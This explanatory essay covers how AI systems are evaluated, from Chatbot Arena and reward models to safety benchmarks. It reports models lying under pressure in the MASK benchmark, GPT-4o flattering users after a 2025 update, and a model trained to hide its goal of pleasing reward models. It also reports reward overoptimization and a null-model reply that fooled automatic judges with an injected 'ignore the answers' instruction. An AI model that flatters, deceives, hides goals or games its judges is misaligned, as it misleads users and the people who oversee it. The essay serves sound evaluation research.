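A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site then estimates every model's rating from all the votes. On its scale, which works as in chess, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes that aren't ties. Collecting enough votes can take weeks or months, so developers often use automatic judges, whose rankings are usually similar. (Scores on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena also rise with general capability.)

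### Where more reward makes answers worse

A reward model is only a proxy for people's preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when developers optimize too hard for its score. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They had the gold model compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then used the smaller models to optimize a language model's answers and scored the results with the gold model.

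One way to improve answers is best-of-$n$ sampling, which means generating $n$ answers and keeping the one that the small reward model rates highest. As $n$ grew, the small model's rating of the chosen answers kept rising, but the gold model's rating rose and then fell. Reinforcement learning produced a similar pattern. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fit the gold ratings:

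$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how much optimization helps at first and $\beta$ how quickly the benefit wears off (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the earlier penalty). For best-of-$n$, $d^2$ equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With invented values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.25 for $\beta$, the results would be:

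| Answers to choose from | $d$ | Improvement in the gold rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training comparisons improved the gold ratings. In their setup, a penalty for drifting from the original model had no benefit beyond that of stopping the process earlier.

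The simplest kind of random noise can't explain the decline. Such noise would make the gold rating rise more slowly than the proxy, as in the regression formula for contest winners, but the gold rating would still rise. Other Goodhart mechanisms were probably at work, such as the language model finding unusual answers that the small reward model scored very inaccurately.

The gold model is not a person, so the exact curve may differ for human judgments. But the pattern also appears in DPO, which has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted how often GPT-4 preferred a trained model's answers. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data but did not identify an explicit law for its effect,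 as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes.

### Does a good reward model produce a good chatbot?

Developers have to choose a reward model before they can see how it affects a chatbot, so they need a benchmark that predicts the effect. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots with different reward models and entered them in Chatbot Arena. Among the top reward models, those with higher *RewardBench* scores tended to produce worse chatbots. The researchers were proposing a rival benchmark, but others also found *RewardBench* too easy. The reward models compared in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) all scored between 86.7% and 93.6% on it.

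Some of the original benchmark's developers helped build a harder version, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). The team used mostly unpublished prompts from real users and checked that none overlapped with 20 common chatbot tests. A reward model usually has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing earns 25% instead of 50%. One model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 93.1% on the old version and 73.1% on the new one.

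Scores on the new version correlated strongly with results from best-of-$n$ sampling. They predicted the results of reinforcement learning less reliably, and that training could go badly if the reward model and the chatbot came from different families of base models. Malik and colleagues therefore warn developers against simply choosing the reward model with the highest score.

*R-Align* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It compared two reward models with similar scores on three benchmarks, including *RewardBench 2*, by using each to train a chatbot. The reward rose steadily in both cases. One chatbot kept improving, but the other's average performance on science, coding and other tasks collapsed.

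*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The usual accuracy score counts every wrong ranking equally, but some errors do no damage during training and a few even help. For example, it hardly matters if a reward model misjudges two answers that the chatbot would almost never give. Scores that accounted for these differences between errors usually predicted results better, though sometimes still weakly.

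*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested whether benchmarks rank reward models in the same order as their results in use. On a rank correlation where 1 is a perfect match, two existing benchmarks scored between 0.03 and 0.14, and the paper's new benchmark scored 0.26 for best-of-$n$ and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. These values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, in which a correlation of 0.37 could easily arise by chance. Reward-model benchmarks can probably identify poor models, but they are little help in choosing among good ones.

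### The same answer to every question

A more obvious weakness of automatic judges is that the replies they grade can manipulate them. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, entered a "null model", a program that gives the same reply to every prompt. Replies that only described themselves as accurate and complete won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The researchers then wrote a reply that imitated the template used to show the judge the two answers. It included an instruction to ignore the real answers and a fake prompt asking for no output, followed by two blank answers. The judge tended to pick the first blank answer, and the researchers had labeled the two so that this choice favored the null model.

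This reply won 76.8% of comparisons after the adjustment for length. The researchers used trial and error on other prompts to find a string of gibberish that, when added to the reply, put the null model at the top of all three benchmarks they tested. One was Arena-Hard-Auto, which has an automatic judge and 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena.

| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified chatbot at the time |
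|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | 9.55 | 8.96 |

AlpacaEval's developers added the length adjustment because automatic judges favor long answers. The null model's reply was short, so the adjustment raised the model's score from 76.9% to 86.5%.

Nobody could sell such a chatbot, and a person would spot the trick at once, so the experiment doesn't suggest that companies got their scores this way. But Zheng and colleagues point out that a high score has promotional value and that a company could use tricks that are harder to notice.

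### Picking the best of 27

Chatbot Arena avoids this problem by using human voters and new prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could gain an advantage in other ways. It examined data on 2 million votes and 243 models, and found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

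To see what a company could gain, the team submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two versions of a larger model, which had done about equally well in Cohere's own tests, received 1059 and 1097.

LMArena, which runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the copies' ratings were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but a company that publishes only its best result benefits from chance differences like these.

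The two sides disagree more about the size of the benefit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures from its simulation. In one place it reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena replied that these figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise the chance of winning an even match from 50% to 52%. It expected this gain to shrink as new votes came in.

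New votes remove the effect of luck, but a company that tests 27 versions also learns what voters like, and it keeps that advantage however many people vote. LMArena considers this good because it helps companies find their best models. That is right if the goal is to please voters. The software developer Simon Willison complained that LMArena had skipped the most interesting criticism, that companies could quietly drop their weaker scores.

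Companies also receive the prompts that visitors send to their models, and many of these prompts recur. Of those from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on three mixtures of data to see how much training on Arena data could help. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of comparisons with a rival on Arena-Hard-Auto. With 30% Arena data it won 42.7%, and with 70% it won 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5% with no Arena data to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%.

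LMArena pointed out that an automatic judge, not human voters, had decided these comparisons. Some of the improvement may also have been real, since the model was being trained on the kinds of requests people make. By September 2025, LMArena was keeping a public log of changes to its methods and had promised to mark some scores as provisional until more people had voted.

### An update that users liked

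On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. According to *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, who helped create InstructGPT, responded that using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

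Before the release, the model had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers reported that its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided to rely on the favorable results despite these concerns. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured whether people liked the answers, and the new reward had trained the model to produce answers people liked.

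OpenAI then added sycophancy tests and said it would treat sycophancy as a reason to block a release, even when users approved. In 2026 Anthropic, as quoted by Willison, also used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. It found some in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, differences that a benchmark score would not have shown.

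### Are preferences the right target?

A perfect measure of people's preferences might still be the wrong thing to aim for. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that most alignment research relies on at least two of four assumptions:

- People act more or less to satisfy their preferences, which a single numerical scale can represent.
- A rational agent, human or artificial, maximizes its expected score on such a scale.
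- An AI system aligned with one person satisfies that person's preferences.
- An AI system aligned with many people satisfies their combined preferences.

They reply that people form preferences from reasons and values, which a choice between two answers doesn't record. One person may choose an answer because it is kind and another because it is accurate. Someone who cares about both may have no common scale for comparing them. Preferences also change with time and context, and combining many people's preferences can hide serious conflicts between them.

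*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form some of their preferences while using an AI system. A system could therefore satisfy its users by changing what they want, and measuring their satisfaction can't show whether it did this or respected their choices.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose aligning each system with standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. A good assistant, for example, sometimes tells people things they don't want to hear. The GPT-4o update pleased its first users but failed to meet that standard.

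Defenders of preference training reply that Ouyang and colleagues never claimed to have captured human values. They also note that OpenAI says it considers whether answers are correct, safe and consistent with its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, as well as whether users like them. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, but this did not help much because the company wasn't testing whether the model complied.

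Researchers could also use the mathematics of preference learning to learn which answer is more honest, or more suitable for a medical assistant, instead of which one people prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize current methods for confusing such specific judgments with overall preferences, but they accept learned rewards for narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values against each other. Their objection therefore applies more strongly to using general approval as the goal than to learning from comparisons. A score for being a good assistant would also become a target once companies competed on it.

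*RewardBench 2* also moves away from preferences, which Malik and colleagues considered too subjective a target. It mostly tests whether reward models recognize answers that are correct, safe or on topic. One category checks that a reward model doesn't strongly favor one of several equally good answers, such as "red" over "green" when someone asks for a color of the rainbow.

### What improved and what did not

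The main gains from preference training held up when new people judged them. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. Reward models predicted the choices of people in their training group with 72.4% accuracy, and those of people outside it with 69.6%. But the new judges came from the same agencies, so they may not represent the wider public. Small leads on a leaderboard deserve less trust, since two copies of one model could rank five places apart.

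Some of the gains also transferred. InstructGPT could follow instructions about computer code and in other languages, although more than 96% of its training data was in English. But training it on the contractors' preferences did not make it less biased. A high score for a reward model is also often a poor predictor of how well the resulting chatbot will perform.

The everyday version of the original concern, that a model won't do what its user asks, has shrunk. GPT-3 often failed in this way, and InstructGPT did so less often. But Christiano and colleagues started from the problem of systems that earn a high reward without doing what people want, and GPT-4o did this with a reward based partly on people's approval. Researchers now understand this failure better. They can describe how improvement turns into decline and, in controlled experiments, predict the decline before it happens.

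Preference benchmarks provide much less evidence about systems with hidden goals, because people compare only the outputs they can see. For their auditing game, Marks and colleagues trained a model that pursued high ratings from reward models and concealed this goal, yet many of its answers could have looked good to a rater. Preference benchmarks also leave out tasks too difficult for people to judge, effects on anyone outside the conversation, and effects that appear only after months of use. Other researchers are working on some of these gaps, including how to train a strong model with a weaker supervisor.

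Preference training can make companies more money than the earlier waves of work could. A robust image classifier makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures than a standard one, and the companies in Gender Shades improved their products after critics had named them. InstructGPT was a better product from the start, since people preferred it to a model more than 100 times its size. Companies therefore had a commercial reason to fund the research and use the results, which probably did more to spread the method than any benchmark did.

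The same commercial value gives companies a reason to raise their scores by whatever means they can. It favors companies that already have the most users. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of Chatbot Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received less than a third. Commercial value also gives companies little reason to work on answers that people need but don't enjoy. OpenAI did withdraw an update that its test users had liked, but only after releasing it to the public.

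## Do safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general capability?

Larger language models usually do better on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. If size alone makes them do better on a safety benchmark too, a rising score on that benchmark is no evidence that safety research worked. A company could train a bigger model, leave its safety methods unchanged, and truthfully report a better safety score. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, the presentation of gains in general capability as gains in safety. If safetywashing is common, the case for benchmarks is much weaker, because quick feedback doesn't help safety researchers if it mostly reflects how much a company spent on training.

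### Comparing a safety score with capability

To check this, Ren and colleagues proposed combining each model's results on ordinary capability benchmarks into one capability score, then seeing whether a safety benchmark ranks many models in the same order as that score does.

To combine the results, they first rescale each capability benchmark so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Model $i$ then has a rescaled result $z_{ij}$ on benchmark $j$, and its capability score is a weighted sum:

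$$\text{capability}_i = \sum_j w_j\, z_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j w_j^2 = 1$$

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models. This sum, called the first principal component, is the single number that best captures how the models differ.

The table below applies the method to five invented models and two capability tests. The two tests get equal weight because there are only two and their scores tend to rise together. On all three safety tests, a higher score means a safer model.

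| Model | Knowledge | Math | Capability score | Truthful answers | Jailbreaks resisted | Dangerous questions it can't answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | −1.96 | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| B | 50% | 20% | −1.06 | 42% | 50% | 70% |
| C | 60% | 45% | 0.44 | 41% | 80% | 55% |
| D | 70% | 35% | 0.54 | 55% | 65% | 60% |
| E | 80% | 60% | 2.04 | 63% | 55% | 30% |
| Rank correlation with capability | | | | 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.9 |

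The last row uses Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the scores and compares only the order of the models. If $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are $n$ models without ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The models rank in the same order for truthful answers as for capability, except that B and C swap places. The squared differences in rank sum to 2, so $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. Anyone who trained a model more capable than E could expect it to give more truthful answers too, without doing any research on truthfulness, but could not expect a better jailbreak score from the added capability alone.

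### The picture in 2024

Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models that anyone could download on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as medicine, school mathematics and common sense. The first principal component explained 70.8% of the variance in the results. They report correlations as percentages and count anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and math scores on the SAT and ACT, two US college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%.

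| What the benchmark is supposed to test | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising systems that know more than people | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 81.2% |
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Alignment with human preferences | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Social bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
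| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −31.4% |
| Social bias when the right answer is "unknown" | BBQ (ambiguous questions) | −37.3% |
| Avoiding harmful behavior in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing" found that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined were highly correlated with general capability. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena scores were also correlated with the computing power used in training, at 79.8% and 61.5% respectively, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of capability tests.

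Preference scores rise with capability, as we'd expect given that people like competent answers. At least some progress on preference training is real, since scale can't explain why people preferred InstructGPT to the much larger GPT-3. But without a comparison that similarly rules out scale, a new model's lead on Chatbot Arena is little evidence that its developers got better at alignment.

A benchmark's name was a poor guide to its correlation with general capability. Researchers describe both ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult natural photographs, and gradient-based attacks as tests of robustness. Among image classifiers, ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on ImageNet-A but −41.8% with accuracy under a gradient-based attack. Ren and colleagues list plausible arguments for and against treating each safety area as separate from capability, and conclude that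 such arguments don't predict the overlap, so researchers have to measure it.

Ren and colleagues go further and call alignment theory counterproductive as a guide to machine learning research. Their data don't support a claim that broad. MT-Bench's high correlation with general capability could mean that alignment is just capability, but it could also mean that MT-Bench is a poor test of what alignment theorists worry about. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that if the dangerous cases persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks don't capture them.

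### One property, two scores

Sometimes the overlap comes from the scoring rule. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what turned out to be true. For a model that states its confidence $c$ in each answer and is right a share $a(c)$ of the time at that confidence, the score splits into two parts:

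$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(a(c)-c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[a(c)(1-a(c))\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose one model assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but its refinement term is 0.6 × 0.4, so it scores 0.24. Another model assigns 90% confidence to every answer and is right 80% of the time. Its overconfidence adds 0.01 to its score, but its refinement term is only 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so it scores 0.17. The Brier score favors the overconfident model because it is more accurate.

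On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while a score based on the calibration term alone had a correlation of 20.1%. The Brier score is still useful for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model, because the model's knowledge stays about the same, but it is misleading for comparing different models.

In principle, researchers could agree to use such benchmarks only for comparisons on a fixed model. Ren and colleagues doubt that such an agreement would last, since early research on image robustness used measures that controlled for capability and later work gradually moved away from them. They give a similar example from BBQ, a bias benchmark that includes questions whose answer is in the text, which its developers meant as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Scores on these clear questions had a 76.8%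 correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind still reported them as a safety result. Ren and colleagues therefore want developers to publish each new safety benchmark's correlation with capability and, where possible, to design benchmarks that exclude capability from the start.

### What the correlations leave open

A property that improves with scale can still matter for safety. If a larger model makes fewer mistakes about drug doses, fewer patients come to harm. Ren and colleagues mostly use the correlation to decide where researchers should work. They argue that safety researchers should spend their time on problems that scale won't fix.

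That is a reasonable default, but it relies on the trend continuing. Larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA because they repeated more popular misconceptions, and the trend reversed only later. A correlation also doesn't measure how good the best model is. The most truthful of 26 models might still be wrong too often for a hospital to use. And scale increases dangerous knowledge along with useful knowledge, so overall risk can grow while many safety scores improve.

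The correlation doesn't show that capability caused the higher scores, either. The companies that can afford the largest models may also do the most safety training. In that case, safety training could have produced part of a score that seems to track capability.

A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero. Scores on MACHIAVELLI hardly varied between models, so its correlation describes small differences. And a benchmark with a strongly negative correlation can still measure capability. WMDP asks about subjects such as dangerous biology and counts wrong answers as safe, so it is largely a knowledge test with the scoring reversed. It is useful for checking whether unlearning has worked, and nobody could use it to pass off a larger model as a safer one, but a company could get an excellent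 score by releasing an incompetent model.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a way to do well on one benchmark with no judgment at all. R-Judge shows a model records of what AI agents did and asks whether each is unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). If a share $\pi$ of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of $\pi$ and a recall of 1, which gives

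$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.69. That beat five of the 21 models tested, all of which could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. The link to capability also depended on the scoring rule. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, but the share of safe records that a model correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16.

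### Which models are in the sample?

All these correlations depend on which models researchers include. Ren and colleagues repeated their analysis on 27 base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chatbots, and said the results generally changed little. That is true of QuALITY and TruthfulQA, but the correlation for ambiguous BBQ questions went from −37.3% for chat models to 30.8% for base models, and the one for CrowS-Pairs went from 28.5% to −31.6%.

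For jailbreaks written by people, the correlation with general capability was −79.2% among base models and −31.4% among chat models. A more capable base model is probably better at carrying out a harmful request, and little stops it from doing so. Chat models have also had varying amounts of training to refuse, which would weaken the correlation. If so, the difference partly reflects the work of safety researchers.

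The small number of models also makes the correlations uncertain. If a study of 26 independent models finds a correlation of 40%, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about zero to 68%. The 26 chat models were not even independent, since eight were different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5. The correlations near 80% are still clearly high, but the sample is too small to reliably separate "low" correlations from "moderate" ones.

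Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between two safety scores that disappeared when they included more models. Among seven models, those that more often labeled harmless records as safe on R-Judge seemed more likely to carry out harmful tasks on AgentHarm, another test of agents. The correlation between the two safety scores was −0.64 with seven models but 0.02 with 18. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

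### Do tests of the same thing agree?

Checking a benchmark against capability is one case of a more general method from psychology. The readings of two thermometers should correlate closely with each other, which psychologists call convergent validity, and less closely with those of a barometer, which they call discriminant validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematics benchmarks. If several measure mathematical reasoning, language models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others.

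Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied both ideas on a much larger scale than the 2024 study. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. They then dropped eight benchmarks, four because models hardly differed on them and four because formatting problems distorted the results.

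Capability benchmarks for the same concept ranked models in consistently similar orders, but safety benchmarks often didn't. For refusal, bias and safety detection (recognizing unsafe content), the correlation between two benchmarks of the same concept was often close to zero or negative. A company could therefore look good or bad on bias depending on which benchmark's results it chose to publish.

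The researchers also predicted held-out answers to individual questions for each pair of benchmarks, once with a single number per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate number for each. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Separate numbers improved the AUC by 0.012 for capability benchmarks of the same concept and by 0.032 for safety benchmarks of the same concept. The difference is small but consistent with the rankings.

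Among capability benchmarks, tests of knowledge correlated with tests of reasoning about as strongly as with one another, so the labels may not describe separate abilities. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, which partly supports the 2024 findings. Some correlations with capability were negative, meaning that more capable models did worse.

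BBQ is the clearest case of a benchmark that may not measure what its label says, which is bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that reads carelessly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The average absolute correlation was 0.15 higher for reasoning (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Companies often publish BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new commercial model.

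This test is somewhat unfair to BBQ, because bias benchmarks agree so poorly that even a perfect measure of bias might correlate weakly with the rest. The wording of the questions is better evidence, because it shows how poor reasoning would lower the score. Another benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, asks models to use someone's race, sex and other details to predict whether they earn more than $50,000, much like the Adult dataset that fairness researchers overused. It correlated more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with bias benchmarks. A model that knows more about real inequality may predict larger differences between groups and get a worse score.

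### The effect of the format

Part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from how they ask and score their questions. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on BBQ's gender questions were closer to those on BBQ's race questions than to those on other benchmarks' gender questions. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they found that whether two benchmarks used a language model as the judge predicted their agreement well. After accounting for this, benchmarks for the same concept agreed no more closely than benchmarks for different concepts.

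This may help explain why other studies seem to disagree about whether safety is one thing or many. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) evaluated models on 37 behaviors, such as honesty and resistance to manipulation, and found a single general factor, meaning that models good at one behavior tended to be good at the others. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) also found shared structure across varied alignment tests, though with few models. But *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) studied 134 models on eight existing safety benchmarks and needed three factors, which together explained 77% of the variance, compared with 47% for one factor.

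Because a single team wrote all 37 tests in one framework, they will be more alike than eight benchmarks from different groups. Some of the general factor could therefore come from the shared method. The factor could also be real, for instance if some companies take more care over all kinds of behavior. Testing the same behaviors in several formats would help distinguish these explanations.

Refusal provides the most consistent evidence that safety benchmarks measure something other than capability. In both large studies, models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on tests of over-refusal. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench were at one end of a factor and an over-refusal test was at the other. This factor was almost unrelated to the one that included TruthfulQA. In Desai and colleagues' data, OR-Bench clearly belonged with other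 over-refusal tests, not with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

So these benchmarks do measure something besides capability, but it may be little more than how readily a model refuses requests. Indiscriminate caution can be mistaken for progress on safety almost as easily as greater capability can. Wang and colleagues have somewhat better evidence. They found that, across 19 models, refusing harmful tasks on AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with resisting jailbreaks on a separate test, even after adjusting for general knowledge. The interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97, and neither test measures harm in the real world.

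Researchers could make many of these comparisons before releasing a benchmark, but they rarely do. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, most of them about capability, and found that 35% of the articles compared their benchmark with others that measure a similar property. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. The review covered papers from leading conferences and may have missed benchmarks that companies released on their own.

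Bean and colleagues recommend separately measuring any skill that a test requires but isn't meant to measure. If a test requires background knowledge, for example, researchers should first find out what each model knows and adjust for that.

### Separating honesty from knowledge

MASK, a benchmark from a team that includes several of the *Safetywashing* researchers, measures honesty separately from factual knowledge. Many companies used truthfulness tests such as TruthfulQA as evidence that their models were honest. But a model can give a false answer because it is mistaken, and learning more facts will then raise its score without making it more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to lie.

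Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The researchers ask the model about it three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts they also ask two indirect questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief, $B$. A separate prompt then puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful, and a second language model extracts what it asserts, $S$. With $T$ as the truth, the definitions are:

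- The model is accurate if $B = T$.
- The model lies if it asserts something and $S \neq B$.

A model that wrongly believes the rate was 8% is still being honest if it says 8% under pressure. It is lying if it correctly believes the rate was 11.4% but writes 4% in a press statement.

Across 27 models, accuracy tended to rise with training compute (a rank correlation of 87.3%), while the honesty score tended to fall (−59.9%). No model shown in the main comparison was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. The rest of the time, models mostly evaded the question or had no consistent belief. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o, out of character, whether it had lied, its answers agreed with the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time.

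The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so a model gets full credit for dodging the question or for having no consistent belief to contradict. Suppose two models each lie 40% of the time when they have a clear belief. A small model with clear beliefs about half the facts lies in 20% of cases and scores 80%, while a large model with clear beliefs about 90% of them lies in 36% of cases and scores 64%. The large model scores lower only because it has clear beliefs more often. Larger models did have more consistent beliefs, so this probably explains some of the negative correlation. Other versions of the score gave weaker but still negative correlations, and the researchers are confident only that honesty did not improve with scale.

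Even that finding may not hold for newer models. A later check, *smarter models lie less*, compared MASK scores with scores on three capability benchmarks, using 24 to 28 models for each. All three correlations were positive (0.15, 0.47 and 0.52), though the lowest could easily be due to chance. It doesn't prove the earlier result wrong, because it used different models and measured capability by test scores, not training compute. Companies may have improved their honesty training alongside everything else, and newer models may also be better at recognizing that a scenario is a test.

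Some of the lies MASK records may also not be the kind people worry about. A model that writes false publicity because its instructions tell it to might be obeying or playing a part rather than trying to deceive anyone. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* leaves separating these possibilities to later research. The difference hardly matters to someone who reads the false publicity, but it matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to know whether a model would lie to its own developers.

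MASK still improves on TruthfulQA as a test of honesty, because a model can't raise its score just by learning more facts. The Center for AI Safety, where several of MASK's creators work, uses it in a public dashboard, described in AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*. The dashboard ranks models on safety and capability separately, which makes safetywashing harder. But it averages MASK scores with scores from tests of jailbreaks, overconfidence and harmful behavior in games. If these properties vary as independently as Desai and colleagues' results suggest, the choice of tests could determine which model ranks as safest.

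### Who keeps a benchmark up to date?

If a benchmark's link with capability can change within a year or two, someone has to keep checking that link. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks in companies and universities. Only one regularly updated a benchmark after publishing it, and he gave each dataset an expected expiration date because he assumed companies would soon train on it. The other four had made no updates and planned none. They lacked the time and money, and often didn't know whether anyone was using their work.

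The industry interviewees didn't use published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations. They relied on people trying to break the system, records of real use, and user complaints. They kept changing their evaluations as new problems appeared. One developer thought companies often published benchmark results for publicity. Another worried that the results gave model developers "a false sense" of safety.

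Five people, recruited mainly through the researchers' contacts, can't represent a field. But if their experience is common, safetywashing may mislead company engineers less than it misleads outsiders. The engineers can see how people use their product and what goes wrong. Customers, journalists and regulators usually have only the published score, and companies rarely let outsiders examine their internal tests.
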